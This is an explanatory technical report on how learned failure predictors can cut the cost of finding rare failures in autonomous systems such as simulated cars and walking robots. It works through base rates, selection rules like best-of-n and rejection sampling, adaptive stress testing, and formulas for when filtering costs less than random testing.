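# Choosing which tests to run with a learned failure predictor: when it saves cost and what it needs

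## Rare failures, costly tests and the terms used to measure them

Developers test self-driving cars, robots and other autonomous systems before release to find failures, but a good system seldom fails, so most of the testing budget goes on tests that it passes. One way to spend less is to generate many possible tests, use a cheap learned model to predict how likely the system is to fail each one, and run only the tests with high scores. Whether this saves anything depends on how rare failures are, how much a test costs and how good the predictions are.

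Much of the evidence for the method comes from *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), by Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind. They trained neural networks to drive a car on randomly generated tracks in TORCS, an open racing simulator. That car is the running example.

### The parts of a test

The *system under test* is the trained agent, model or controller whose failures the tester is looking for. In the driving example, it includes both the network and the rule that turns the network's output into an action, so changing the rule changes the system under test. The network outputs a probability for each possible action, and Uesato and colleagues found that always taking the most likely action, instead of sampling one, cut the failure probability roughly in half.

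A *setting* is everything the tester can choose before a test starts. For the car, this is the shape of the track, described by 12 numbers that give the positions and curvatures of the points the road passes through. An *evaluation* is one run of the system under test in one setting, with a result of failure or no failure.

Each test needs an unambiguous rule for what counts as a failure. For the car, it is any collision with a wall. The same researchers also tested a simulated humanoid whose task is to stand, and it fails if its head drops below 0.7 metres at any moment. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) gives the field's general definition of a failure as any violation of a stated safety property. One of its examples, from aviation, is that two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally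 and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same time.

The same setting can lead to different outcomes, because the agent may choose some actions at random and the environment may vary from run to run. Uesato and colleagues therefore write the verdict as c(x, Z), which is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Here x is the setting and Z is all the randomness that the tester neither controls nor observes. Each setting x has its own failure probability, so one run without a failure on a track does not prove that the track is safe for the car.

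The *base rate*, written p, is the share of settings on which the system fails when settings are drawn at random from a chosen distribution. If outcomes vary between runs, p is the average of the settings' failure probabilities, which is the chance that one evaluation in a randomly drawn setting ends in failure. It depends on both the system and the distribution. For example, the track generator places its points at random and discards any track that crosses itself. A generator that produced sharper bends would probably give the same car a higher p.

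A base rate also doesn't show how the risk is spread across settings. Suppose p is 1 in 1,000. If the car always crashes on one track in every thousand and never on the others, a model that could identify the bad tracks would let testers find a crash on their first attempt. If the car instead crashes once in a thousand runs on every track, choosing tracks doesn't help, because all the risk comes from Z. Most systems presumably fall between these extremes, and selecting settings helps only to the extent that some settings are riskier than others.

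### What random testing costs

*Random testing*, which some papers call vanilla Monte Carlo, means evaluating settings drawn at random, with no filter. Let E be the expected number of evaluations up to and including the first failure. The first evaluation shows no failure with probability 1 − p, in which case the tester should expect to need E more. So E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p.

For five driving agents that Uesato and colleagues tested, this expected number of evaluations ranged from 200 to 2,700, with a median of 1,000, or 2.7 hours of simulation. For five humanoid agents, it ranged from 60,000 to 180,000, with a median of 110,000, or about 77 hours.

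These are averages, and a tester can be unlucky. The chance of seeing no failure in N independent evaluations is (1 − p)^N, which for small p is close to e^(−pN). Take the median car, with p = 1/1,000. After 100 random tracks the chance of a clean record is still 90%. After 1,000 tracks, the expected number to a first crash, it is 37%. The tester needs about 3,000 tracks to bring it down to 5%. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure takes 3/p evaluations. (An appendix to *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* puts the chance of a clean record after 2/p evaluations above 50%. That is a slip, since the formula printed beside it gives e^(−2), about 13.5%.)

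A tester could wrongly conclude that the humanoid never falls, even after running more episodes than were used to train it. With p = 1/110,000 and N = 300,000, which is slightly more than the number of training episodes, the chance of seeing no fall is about e^(−2.73), or 6.5%. Testers usually run far fewer episodes, and with 10,000 the chance is 91%. Random testing is also poor at choosing between systems when all of them are fairly reliable. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent, saved at different points in training, and 36 of them never failed in the random tests, so the tests gave no reason to prefer any one of those 36 to another.

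For a physical car the numbers are much larger. Uesato and colleagues imagine a company that decides one at-fault accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. Any car with a failure probability above 1 in 100 million per mile is then not worth deploying. The company must drive at least 100 million miles to be reasonably confident that its car is below that limit. That distance is a minimum because a car exactly at the limit would have a 37% chance of completing it without an accident.

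Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, formalize the same difficulty by showing that 1/p samples do not reliably distinguish a car that has accidents with probability p from one that never has any. They also point out that testing must start again after a change to the code, because nobody can know whether the change has introduced a new failure.

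The worst outcomes can realistically be as rare as one in 100 million miles. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, estimates 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles for 2025 (*Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025*, 2026). Kalra and Paddock used a rate of 1.09 in *Driving to Safety* (RAND Corporation, 2016) and calculated that autonomous cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence. This would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

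Waymo has now driven almost that far, though only after putting its cars into service. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. At the national rate, human drivers would have been involved in roughly three deaths over that distance, though this comparison is crude because Waymo's cars drive in a handful of cities. That is enough driving to compare injury crashes, which are far more common. It is still too little to isolate fatal crashes in the statistics, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, a French press report of September 2026.

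Simulation makes each mile cheaper but doesn't reduce the number of miles needed. Corso and colleagues therefore describe random search as inefficient, or even intractable, when failures are rare. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) argues that this rarity, combined with the very large number of ways traffic situations can differ, is the root cause of the safety problem for self-driving cars.

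### Finding a failure and measuring a failure rate

*Failure search* is the task of finding at least one failure, or a given number of them, at the lowest cost. A team debugging its car needs this. *Failure-rate estimation* is the task of measuring the failure rate p. A regulator or a company needs this to decide whether the car is good enough to release. Corso and colleagues call these tasks falsification and failure probability estimation.

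Estimating the failure rate p takes many more evaluations than finding one failure, because an estimate based on one failure is very imprecise. After k failures, the 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96/√k times the estimate to either side. Estimating p to within 20% therefore requires k = (1.96/0.2)², or about 96 failures, and random testing needs 96/p evaluations on average to find that many. For the car with p = 1/1,000, that is 96,000 evaluations, compared with 1,000 to find a first crash. Kalra and Paddock apply the same formula to the rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and get 8.8 billion miles, which their fleet of 100 cars would take about 400 years to drive.

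A rougher estimate takes fewer evaluations. Uesato and colleagues required only that the estimate fall within a factor of three of the true failure probability p, 95% of the time. Random testing still needed 11,000 evaluations for driving and 510,000 for the humanoid.

The tasks also differ in how many kinds of failure the tester has to find. Suppose the car crashes on tight bends and also, for an unrelated reason, at the end of long straights. A tester who finds only the crashes on bends has succeeded at failure search, but an estimate of p based only on those crashes would be too low because it leaves out the crashes on straights. Methods built for search tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most likely or the most severe, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024). A large saving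 in failure search therefore does not imply a similar saving in estimation.

### A cheap filter and how to describe it

By DeepMind's figures, one run of the car takes roughly ten seconds of simulation. A physical run requires a car, a road and a human test driver. A small neural network can process the 12 numbers that describe a track in almost no time. A *failure predictor* is a fast learned model like this that scores how likely a setting is to cause a failure. The tester can generate thousands of candidate tracks, score them all, and evaluate only those that score above a threshold or rank highest. The predictor need not be very accurate to help, as a small invented example shows.

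Suppose the generator produces 100,000 candidate tracks and the car would crash on 100 of them, so p = 0.001. For simplicity, repeating a test on the same track always gives the same outcome. The filter lets 2,000 tracks through.

| | Car would crash | Car would not crash | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter lets through | 80 | 1,920 | 2,000 |
| Filter discards | 20 | 97,980 | 98,000 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

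The *acceptance rate*, a, is the share of candidates that the filter lets through to evaluation (2,000 of 100,000, or 2%). *Recall*, r, is the share of failure-causing candidates that it lets through (80 of 100, or 80%). *Precision* is the share of evaluated candidates that turn out to be failures (80 of 2,000, or 4%). *Lift* is precision divided by the base rate, 0.04/0.001 = 40, so each evaluation is 40 times as likely to find a failure as it would be under random testing. The expected number of evaluations to a first failure falls from 1,000 to 25. That count excludes the work of building the predictor and scoring the candidates, which a fair comparison has to include.

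Lift also equals r/a. Out of M candidate settings, the filter lets through aM, of which rpM are failures, so precision is rp/a. Dividing by p gives a lift of r/a. In the example, this is again 0.8/0.02 = 40. A filter that discarded settings at random would keep the same fraction of failures as of all settings, so r would equal a and the lift would be 1.

This filter scores poorly on the usual measures for classifiers. Of every 100 tracks it flags, 96 are false alarms, and its overall accuracy is 98.06%, while a useless filter that discarded every track would reach 99.9%. Any classifier has this problem when the cases it looks for are rare. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* gives the example of detecting a rare disease, where it is extremely hard to achieve both high precision and high recall. But in testing, a false alarm wastes one evaluation, and under random testing 999 of every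 1,000 evaluations show no failure anyway.

A tester who only wants a crash to study can ignore the 20 crashes in the discarded row, but one who wants to estimate p can't. Dividing the 80 observed crashes by the 2,000 evaluations gives 4%, which is 40 times too high, and dividing them by all 100,000 candidates gives 0.08%, which is a fifth too low. In practice, the tester also doesn't know that the discarded row contains 20 crashes, because nobody ran the car on those tracks. The tester can calculate precision and acceptance rate from the test log, but needs other information to estimate recall.

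## How a failure predictor selects settings to test

In the example with 100,000 tracks, the tester could run every candidate that scores above a threshold. A tester can also run only the highest-scoring candidate in each batch, or accept candidates at random with a probability that rises with the score. Random acceptance is a form of rejection sampling, a standard statistical technique.

### Rejection sampling

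Rejection sampling turns draws from one probability distribution into draws from another. Suppose someone has a fair die but wants the results of a loaded one, on which a six comes up twice as often as any other number. They roll the fair die and keep every six. For any other number, they toss a coin and keep the roll only if the coin lands heads. The probability of rolling and keeping a six is 1/6, and the probability of rolling and keeping a three is 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/12, so sixes are twice as common as threes among the rolls they keep. On average, they discard 5 of every 12 rolls.

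Suppose we can draw from a density p_X(x) but want draws from q(x). We choose a constant M large enough that q(x) ≤ M·p_X(x) for every x. We then draw x from p_X and accept it with probability q(x)/(M·p_X(x)); otherwise we discard it and draw again. The chance of drawing x and accepting it is p_X(x) × q(x)/(M·p_X(x)) = q(x)/M. This is proportional to q(x), so the accepted draws follow q, and each one takes M draws on average. No suitable M exists if q includes outcomes that p_X never produces.

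In testing, p_X is the distribution from which the generator draws settings, and f(x) is the predictor's score, between 0 and 1. If the tester accepts each candidate with probability f(x)^α, where α is a positive number, the accepted settings have a density proportional to f(x)^α·p_X(x). The tester only needs a way to draw from p_X, not a formula for it. This helps with the track generator, whose distribution has no simple formula because the generator discards tracks that cross themselves.

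The name "rejection sampling" can be confusing, because people who train language models often use it to mean generating N answers and keeping the one or few with the highest scores. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* distinguishes this usage from the statistical one, and the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that the name comes from computational statistics.

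### Three selection rules applied to the same ten tracks

Under the *threshold rule*, the tester sets a cut-off, scores every candidate and runs all those that score at or above it. The cut-off determines the acceptance rate.

Under the *best-of-n rule*, the tester draws n candidates, scores them and runs only the one with the highest score. If the system doesn't fail, the tester discards the batch and repeats with n new candidates. Uesato and colleagues used this rule for failure search, with n = 1,000 for driving and n = 10,000 for the humanoid. The acceptance rate is 1/n, so the lift is at most n.

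In *rejection sampling*, the tester draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each candidate and runs the candidate if the number is at most f(x)^α. Setting α to 0 accepts every candidate, which is random testing, and raising α concentrates the tests on candidates with high scores. Uesato and colleagues used this rule to estimate failure rates. For that purpose, α = 1/2 gives the most precise estimate if the predictor is perfect. They suggest that a larger α may work better if the predictor's scores are too high, and a smaller α if they are too low.

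The table applies the rules to ten invented tracks. The scores are far higher than a good car would get, to keep the arithmetic easy to follow.

| Track | Score f | Threshold of 0.3 | Best of ten | Chance of a test, α = 1/2 | Chance of a test, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.64 | run | run | 80% | 64% |
| B | 0.49 | run | – | 70% | 49% |
| C | 0.36 | run | – | 60% | 36% |
| D | 0.16 | – | – | 40% | 16% |
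| E | 0.09 | – | – | 30% | 9% |
| F | 0.04 | – | – | 20% | 4% |
| G | 0.04 | – | – | 20% | 4% |
| H | 0.01 | – | – | 10% | 1% |
| I | 0.01 | – | – | 10% | 1% |
| J | 0.01 | – | – | 10% | 1% |
| Expected number of tests | | 3 | 1 | 3.5 | 1.85 |
| Crashes per test, if the scores are right | | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.44 |

Testing these tracks at random would find 0.185 crashes per test, so every rule does better than random if the scores are right. Best of ten finds the most crashes per test. Rejection sampling with α = 1/2 finds about half as many, because it runs 40% of its tests on tracks D to J and skips track A one time in five.

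In return, it can test tracks that the other rules skip. Tracks D to J would account for about a fifth of the crashes if the car drove all ten tracks, but a threshold of 0.3 excludes them all. The chance of testing at least one of them in a single pass through the list is 80% with α = 1/2 and 32% with α = 1.

The rules also differ in how much they depend on the size of the scores. Suppose the predictor ranks candidates correctly but gives each one half the score it should. Best of ten still runs track A. Rejection sampling accepts fewer candidates but in the same proportions, so the tester only has to score more candidates for each test. But a threshold of 0.3 now accepts only track A. A tester who doesn't trust the absolute scores can avoid this by running a fixed share of candidates, such as the top 2%, instead of setting a threshold score.

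### Why not repeat the worst setting?

If the predictor were perfect, the tester would minimize the expected number of evaluations needed to find a failure by repeatedly running the system in the single setting where it is most likely to fail, rather than by following any of these rules. Uesato and colleagues state this result but leave the proof to the reader. Let m be the highest failure probability of any setting. Whichever settings the tester chooses, and however they use earlier results, each evaluation ends in failure with probability at most m. The chance of seeing no failure in the first k evaluations is therefore at least (1 − m)^k. The expected number of evaluations is the sum of these chances over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, so it is at least 1/m. Repeating the worst setting takes exactly 1/m evaluations on average, so no strategy needs fewer. If track A were the worst track and its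 score were right, the tester would expect a crash after about 1.6 runs.

The proof assumes that the tester knows every failure probability exactly, so they learn nothing from a run without a failure. With a learned predictor, such a run is evidence that the score was too high. In the extreme case where the same track always gives the same outcome, a tester who keeps repeating a track the car has already passed will never see a crash.

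Uesato and colleagues give two reasons for not simply running the setting with the highest predicted score. That setting may be hard to find, and the system's real failure probability there may not be high. The second problem is serious because picking the highest score out of many favors settings that the predictor overrates, as well as those where the system is likely to fail.

Suppose 1 track in 100 has a certain gentle S-bend that is harmless, but the predictor gives every such track a score of 0.9. A tester who keeps running the top-scored track may never find a crash. Best of 1,000 does little better if no other track scores as high, because only about 1 batch in 23,000 has no track with the bend. With best of ten, about nine batches in ten have none, so the tester wastes only about a tenth of the tests. Under rejection sampling with α = 1/2, the tester accepts 95% of the tracks with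 the bend, but these are only 1% of the candidates. If the tester accepts 5% of all other tracks, about 16% of the tests are wasted.

A smaller n therefore protects against errors in the predictor but makes selection weaker when the predictor is right. Uesato and colleagues didn't tune n, because a tester with a fixed budget who wants a single failure couldn't tune it either. In both of their domains, raising n further still reduced the number of tests needed to find a failure, which suggests that their predictors' highest scores were mostly accurate.

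Even with a perfect predictor, a tester may not want to repeat the worst setting, because a team fixing its car learns little from ten crashes on the same bend. Best-of-n gives some variety because it draws a new batch each time, but the selected tracks may still be similar. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that more sophisticated methods could choose more diverse settings.

### Directed search

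All the rules so far select from settings the generator has already produced. *Directed search* instead changes or generates settings to move towards failure. Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* divides the algorithms for generating such tests into optimization, path planning, reinforcement learning and importance sampling.

To move towards failure, a search needs results that show which settings came closer to it, and "no crash" doesn't show this. The cross-entropy method, a classical technique for rare events, draws a batch of settings, keeps those that came closest to failure, shifts the sampling distribution towards them and repeats. If the only result is failure or no failure, and the humanoid falls once in 110,000 episodes, almost every batch contains no failures and so gives no basis for choosing which settings to keep. Uesato and colleagues gave this as their reason for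 not comparing their method with the cross-entropy method.

The tester can address this in two ways. One is to measure how close each run came to failure, for example by recording the smallest distance between two aircraft. The other is to train a model to predict what will happen in each setting, search for settings where the predictions look interesting, and run the real system only to check those.

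Bhatt, Tjanaka and colleagues took the second approach in *Deep Surrogate Assisted Generation of Environments* (2022). They wanted a large collection of game levels that make an agent behave in different ways, so they divided the possible behaviours into a grid of cells, for example by the length of the agent's path, and tried to fill each cell with the best level they could find. This is called quality diversity optimization. The share of filled cells is the *coverage*, and the overall score is the sum of the levels' quality.

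The method starts by running the agent on random levels and training a neural network, the *surrogate*, on the results. It then repeats three steps:

1. A search algorithm proposes new levels, the surrogate predicts how the agent would behave on each, and the algorithm uses the predictions to fill a provisional grid. The agent doesn't run at all during this step.
2. The method divides the provisional grid into regions, picks a random level from each region and runs the agent on those levels. The real results go into the final grid.
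3. The surrogate trains on the new results, which corrects some of its errors before the next round.

The surrogate first predicts how often the agent will visit each tile of the level, then uses the resulting map to predict the quality and the behaviour.

The researchers tested the method in two domains. In the first, a trained agent walked through mazes. A maze counted as good if it had a solution, and the grid's axes were the number of wall cells and the agent's average path length. In the second, a planning algorithm played Super Mario levels generated by a neural network. Quality was the share of the level that the algorithm completed, and the axes were the number of tiles of a certain type in the upper half of the level and the number of jumps. Because outcomes varied between runs, each evaluation averaged 50 runs in the maze and 5 in Mario.

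They allowed 100,000 evaluations for mazes and 10,000 for Mario, and averaged the results over five trials.

| Method | Maze score | Maze coverage | Mario score | Mario coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 16,447 | 40% | 4,362 | 30% |
| Surrogate without the visit map or the selection by region | 11,740 | 28% | 1,306 | 11% |
| Search without a surrogate | 10,481 | 25% | 1,840 | 13% |
| Random levels | 5,200 | 13% | 93 | 1% |

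For mazes, the full method needed about 34,000 evaluations to match the score that search without a surrogate reached after 100,000. For Mario, it reached a score of 1,306 in about 2,500 evaluations, while search without a surrogate needed 5,800.

A surrogate did not always help. In Mario, the simplest version did worse than the search with no surrogate because it ran the agent on every level in the provisional grid, which used up the budget in a few large rounds. In the maze domain, methods that ran every level in the grid completed only 6 or 7 rounds, while those that picked one level per region completed about 220. Bhatt and colleagues found that extra rounds helped mostly by allowing new data to correct the surrogate's errors. Even so, the final surrogate's predictions of path length in the maze were off by 97 steps on average, on a scale that runs to 648.

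The study rewarded solvable mazes and Mario levels that the player could complete, so it was not designed to find failures. Failures still appear along one edge of the maze grid, where a path length of 648 means that the agent never reached the goal. The agent got stuck in the top half of one maze with only 43 wall cells but solved another with 100 wall cells and several dead ends, so a tester who looked for failures only in mazes with many walls would have missed this one.

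The comparison also leaves out the most relevant method, a filter applied to random levels. The Mario results suggest that such a filter would have covered little of the grid. Ten thousand random levels filled 1% of it, because random inputs to the generative network produced very similar levels. A filter can score many more random levels than that, but they would be no more varied.

### Adaptive stress testing

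*Adaptive stress testing* is a form of directed search in which a reinforcement learning algorithm interferes with the environment while the system is running. In *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020), the algorithm chooses an action for the environment at each time step, such as a pedestrian's movement. The simulator carries out the action, lets the system under test respond, and returns the action's likelihood and whether a failure occurred. The algorithm converts these into a reward and learns which actions lead to failure.

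*Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2023) defines the reward at each step as log p(x_t) − Δd + R. Here x_t is the disturbance that the algorithm chose and p(x_t) is its probability in normal operation, so unlikely disturbances lower the reward. Δd is the change in the distance to failure, so moving closer to failure raises the reward. R is a bonus given only when the system fails. Together these terms steer the search towards the most likely way for the system to fail. Some versions apply the distance term only at the end. For example, the standard reward in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) subtracts the miss distance if a simulation finishes without a failure.

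Researchers have used the method mainly on aircraft. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports several categories of near mid-air collision in a prototype of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of approaching aircraft, and the results became part of the case for certifying ACAS X. Lipkis and Agogino, at NASA, tested a version for small drones. The algorithm controlled the pilots' turns, climbs and accelerations, and a failure occurred when two aircraft came within 50 feet horizontally and 15 feet vertically. The learned disturbances produced a failure in 97% of attempts. This figure shows how reliably the trained algorithm can reproduce failures, but we can't calculate the lift without the base rate. For cars, *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) found that deep reinforcement learning discovered failures that were more likely to occur, and did so more efficiently, than an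 older tree-search algorithm.

A filter chooses only the setting x, while adaptive stress testing also controls part of the randomness Z. Adaptive stress testing could therefore find crashes even for a car that is equally likely to crash on every track. But it needs a simulator that the tester can control at every step, and usually a measure of distance to failure.

It can also find failures that are too rare for a filter to find. One of Lipkis and Agogino's examples has a failure probability of about 4 in 10 trillion. Their algorithm trained on 25,000 runs, then estimated that probability to the right order of magnitude from 10 million further samples. Only about one in 2.5 trillion random candidates would fail, so even a filter that scored a million candidates per second would take roughly a month to reach each failure.

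### Filtering during or after a run

A filter can also decide shortly after a run starts. *CoachNet* (Amirloo Abolfathi, Luo and colleagues, 2021) starts a run of a simulated walking robot, predicts the probability that the robot will fall, and is more likely to stop the run if a fall seems unlikely. A recurrent neural network predicts the robot's later states from its first five, and a second network uses both to estimate a failure probability f. The run continues with probability min(f^α + μ, 1), where μ is a small positive number, so every run has some chance of continuing.

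This is rejection sampling with a minimum acceptance probability. The researchers decided against a fixed threshold because the predictor will make errors, especially on unfamiliar runs, and a strict cut-off could restrict the robot to a narrow set of situations. They used the method to train the robot on situations it had not yet mastered, rather than to test it. Robots trained this way failed almost half as often in later tests as robots trained on random runs.

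A decision made early in a run can use more information than one made before it starts, because the first steps reveal some of the randomness in Z. In three walking tasks, the average predicted failure probability was 0.84 to 0.97 for runs that ended in failure and 0.14 to 0.25 for runs that didn't. If failures were rare and a tester continued each run with probability f, those averages would give a lift of about 3 to 7. This lift is modest, partly because the training data contained far more failures than a random sample would, which tends to raise the scores. A larger α would favour high scores more strongly.

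Stopping a run early saves the most when the run itself takes most of the time and effort, as in simulation. It saves much less on a physical car, because the tester has to prepare the car, the road and the driver before the run can start. The minimum μ also limits the savings. With μ = 0.01, at least 1% of all runs continue however safe they look. If the tester can continue only 2% of runs, half of that budget goes to what is effectively random testing.

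Developers also use classifiers to block a model's failures. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, built a system that adds one sentence to a three-sentence story and must never introduce an injury to a character. A language model generates candidate sentences, a classifier scores each one for injury, and the system discards any that score above a threshold. A tester would instead keep the flagged cases and examine them. This classifier also has an easier task than a failure predictor because it scores finished sentences, while a failure predictor must give its score before the system produces anything.

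Blocking requires very high recall, since every failure the classifier misses reaches the user. The researchers therefore had the system reject any sentence to which the classifier gave more than about a 0.2% chance of containing an injury. In a test on about 100,000 passages, their final classifier missed 2 of the 2,447 that contained injuries. It also flagged about a quarter of the harmless passages. These false alarms mattered little because the generator could try again, and human raters judged the filtered stories almost as good as unfiltered ones.

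With those settings, the same classifier would be a poor way to save on tests. Its recall is 99.9%, but it flags about 26% of all passages, so its lift is just under 4, compared with 40 for the invented track filter. Raising the threshold would reduce the number of tests per injury found, but the classifier would miss more injuries.

Contractors could also find misses fairly quickly, despite the classifier's high recall on random passages. With the help of a software tool, they took 26 minutes on average to write a passage with an injury that the final classifier missed, up from 13 minutes before the researchers trained the classifier on examples of such attacks.

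### What filtering gains and gives up

To filter candidate settings, a tester needs a way to generate them, a score for each one, and a yes-or-no verdict on whether a run failed. The tester doesn't need the score's gradient (which shows how to change a setting to raise its score), a measure of how close a run came to failure, or step-by-step control of the simulator. Filtering therefore suits systems that the tester can start and observe but not control during a run.

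A filter finds failures only in settings that the generator could have produced. Uesato and colleagues deliberately restricted their method to the distribution of settings on which they had trained the agent. For the humanoid, they collected about 60 million starting poses by recording another trained agent as it stood and moved. They left out the first ten seconds of each recording and any recording that ended in a fall, so that standing was possible from every pose. A directed search that was free to change the humanoid's 21 joints could easily produce a pose from which no controller could recover, and testers would learn nothing about the controller under test from a fall there.

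The same restriction means that a filter can't find failures in settings the generator never produces. The humanoid only started in poses that the other agent had adopted. The simulated car always drove alone, so no track could reveal how it would respond to another driver. A predictor trained on those tracks would not reveal this gap, because its scores only compare the candidates it receives.

A tester can add other cars to the generator, or use a directed search to propose candidates for the filter to score. Either change alters the distribution of settings, so a failure rate measured on the new candidates does not apply to the old ones. A broader generator may also produce many more harmless settings for each dangerous one. The tester then has to score more candidates to find a setting worth running, and the predictor has to be accurate over a wider range of conditions.

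## When filtering costs less than random testing

A filter reduces the number of evaluations, but the tester has to generate and score many candidates that they never test. Filtering uses fewer resources than random testing when evaluations take a lot of resources, candidates take few, and the tester wants enough failures to justify building a predictor.

### The cost of each failure found

Let g be the cost of generating one candidate setting, d the cost of scoring it and e the cost of testing the system in it, all in the same unit, such as dollars or seconds. For the simulated car, g is the cost of generating a track, d the cost of passing it through the predictor and e the cost of running the simulation. The cost formulas below are original to this report and rely only on the definitions of the base rate p, the acceptance rate a and the recall r.

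Under random testing, each setting costs g + e, and a share p of settings fail. Finding one failure therefore costs (g + e)/p on average.

With a filter, every candidate costs g + d, and a share a of the candidates also cost e. A candidate leads to an observed failure only if the system would fail on it and the filter lets it through, which has probability pr. The average cost of each failure is therefore

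(g + d)/(pr) + ea/(pr).

The first term is the cost of 1/(pr) candidates. This is more than the 1/p settings that random testing needs, because the filter discards some failures. The second term is the cost of a/(pr) evaluations, where a/(pr) is 1 divided by the precision. Building the predictor adds a fixed cost F, or F/K per failure if the tester wants K failures.

Leaving F aside, suppose the recall is 80% and the acceptance rate is 5%. Then 100 candidates put through the filter yield as many failures as 80 random tests. In general, one filtered candidate costs g + d + ae on average and is worth r random tests, which cost r(g + e). Filtering is cheaper when g + d + ae < r(g + e), which rearranges to

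e(r − a) > g(1 − r) + d.

The left side is the saving on evaluations. In the example, the tester runs 5 instead of 80, which saves 75. The right side is the extra spending on candidates, since the tester generates 100 instead of 80 and has to score them all.

The condition can hold only if r is greater than a, so the filter has to be better than chance. But even a filter that is much better than chance costs more than random testing if candidates are too expensive.

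### The same filter at different prices

Suppose an invented system has p = 0.001, and a filter has a recall of 80% and lets through 5% of harmless candidates (its *false positive rate*). The acceptance rate is 0.001 × 0.8 + 0.999 × 0.05 = 0.05075. The precision is 0.0008/0.05075, or about 1.6%, so the tester runs about 63 evaluations for each failure found, and about 62 of them are false alarms.

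Suppose generating a setting costs 1, scoring it costs 0.1 and evaluating the system in it costs 100. Under random testing, finding one failure costs 101/0.001 = 101,000. With the filter, finding one failure takes 1,250 candidates. Generating them costs 1,250, scoring them costs 125 and evaluating the flagged ones costs about 6,344, for a total of about 7,720. The filter cuts the cost per failure by a factor of about 13, even though more than 98% of the settings it flags don't cause a failure.

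The table compares this with two other sets of prices for the same filter.

| Generate, score, evaluate | Random testing, per failure | Filtering, per failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.1, 100 | 101,000 | 7,720 | 13 times cheaper |
| 1, 1, 1 | 2,000 | 2,563 | 28% more expensive |
| 100, 0.1, 1 | 101,000 | 125,188 | 24% more expensive |

In the second row, scoring a setting costs as much as evaluating the system in it, so the tester might as well run the test. With g = d = 1, the evaluation cost e only has to reach about 1.6 for the filter to break even.

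In the third row, a random test costs 101, as in the first row, but nearly all of that cost comes from generating the setting. This could happen if the predictor needed photographs of a finished test track, because the tester would have to build every road before scoring it. The filter would then save only the small cost of running the test, and the tester would have to build 25% more roads to make up for the failures the filter discards. A tester can often avoid this by scoring a description of the setting, such as the 12 numbers for a track, and building only the settings that pass.

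Failures may also have a cost of their own. If every crash wrecks a car worth 50,000, each failure costs that much more under either method. In the first row, random testing would then cost 151,000 per failure and filtering 57,720, so the saving would shrink from 13-fold to less than threefold.

### Limits on the saving

Filtering reduces the number of evaluations per failure by at most a factor of r/a, the lift. The lift can't exceed 1/p, because random testing needs 1/p evaluations per failure and even a perfect filter needs one. The saving in total cost is always smaller than the lift, because the total also includes the cost of the candidates.

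When failures are rare, nearly every setting the filter accepts is a false alarm, so the acceptance rate is almost equal to the false positive rate. The lift is therefore close to recall divided by the false positive rate, which doctors call the positive likelihood ratio. For the invented filter this is 0.8/0.05 = 16, and the exact lift is 15.8. The approximation doesn't depend on p, so the same filter would give a lift of about 16 even if the system failed once in a million settings. Finding each failure would still take about 62,500 evaluations, compared with a million under random testing.

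To do better, the tester needs a lower false positive rate. The next table keeps recall at 80% and uses the first set of prices.

| False positive rate | Evaluations per failure | Lift | Cost per failure | Saving in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 251 | 4 | 26,450 | 3.8-fold |
| 5% | 63 | 16 | 7,720 | 13-fold |
| 0.5% | 7.2 | 138 | 2,099 | 48-fold |
| 0.05% | 1.6 | 616 | 1,537 | 66-fold |
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,475 | 68-fold |

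Reducing the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% cuts the cost by nearly three quarters, but going from 0.05% to zero saves only 4%, because by then the tester spends almost all the money on the 1,250 candidates needed for each failure. The cost can't fall below (g + d)/(pr), however few false alarms the filter raises. Candidates cost more than evaluations once the acceptance rate drops below (g + d)/e, which is 1.1% at these prices.

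Very rare failures bring testers close to this limit. Suppose p is one in a million and the tester can still run only 63 evaluations per failure. The filter must then accept about 1 candidate in 20,000. If it does so without losing recall, finding each failure costs about 1.38 million, and 99.5% of that goes to generating and scoring candidates. The tester would therefore benefit more from a faster generator or a smaller network than from a faster simulator, which would barely reduce the total.

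### Choosing how strict to be

A stricter threshold lowers both the acceptance rate and the recall, so the tester wastes fewer evaluations but needs more candidates to find each failure. The best threshold gives the lowest average cost per failure, C. If the scores are accurate probabilities of failure, the tester should run a candidate whenever its score is above e/C, where e is the cost of one evaluation. Evaluating a candidate with score s costs e/s per expected failure, so running it lowers the average cost if e/s is below C and raises it if e/s is above C.

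If the best achievable cost, C, were 7,720 and an evaluation cost 100, the threshold would be about 1.3%. This is 13 times the base rate, but a person looking for likely failures would probably consider it very low. If candidates become more expensive, C rises and the threshold falls, so the tester discards fewer of them.

In experiments by Uesato and colleagues, a best-of-n rule found a driving crash after a median of 5 evaluations and a humanoid fall after a median of 33. They report median reductions of 198-fold and 3,100-fold compared with random testing. The reduction can't exceed n, which was 1,000 for driving and 10,000 for the humanoid.

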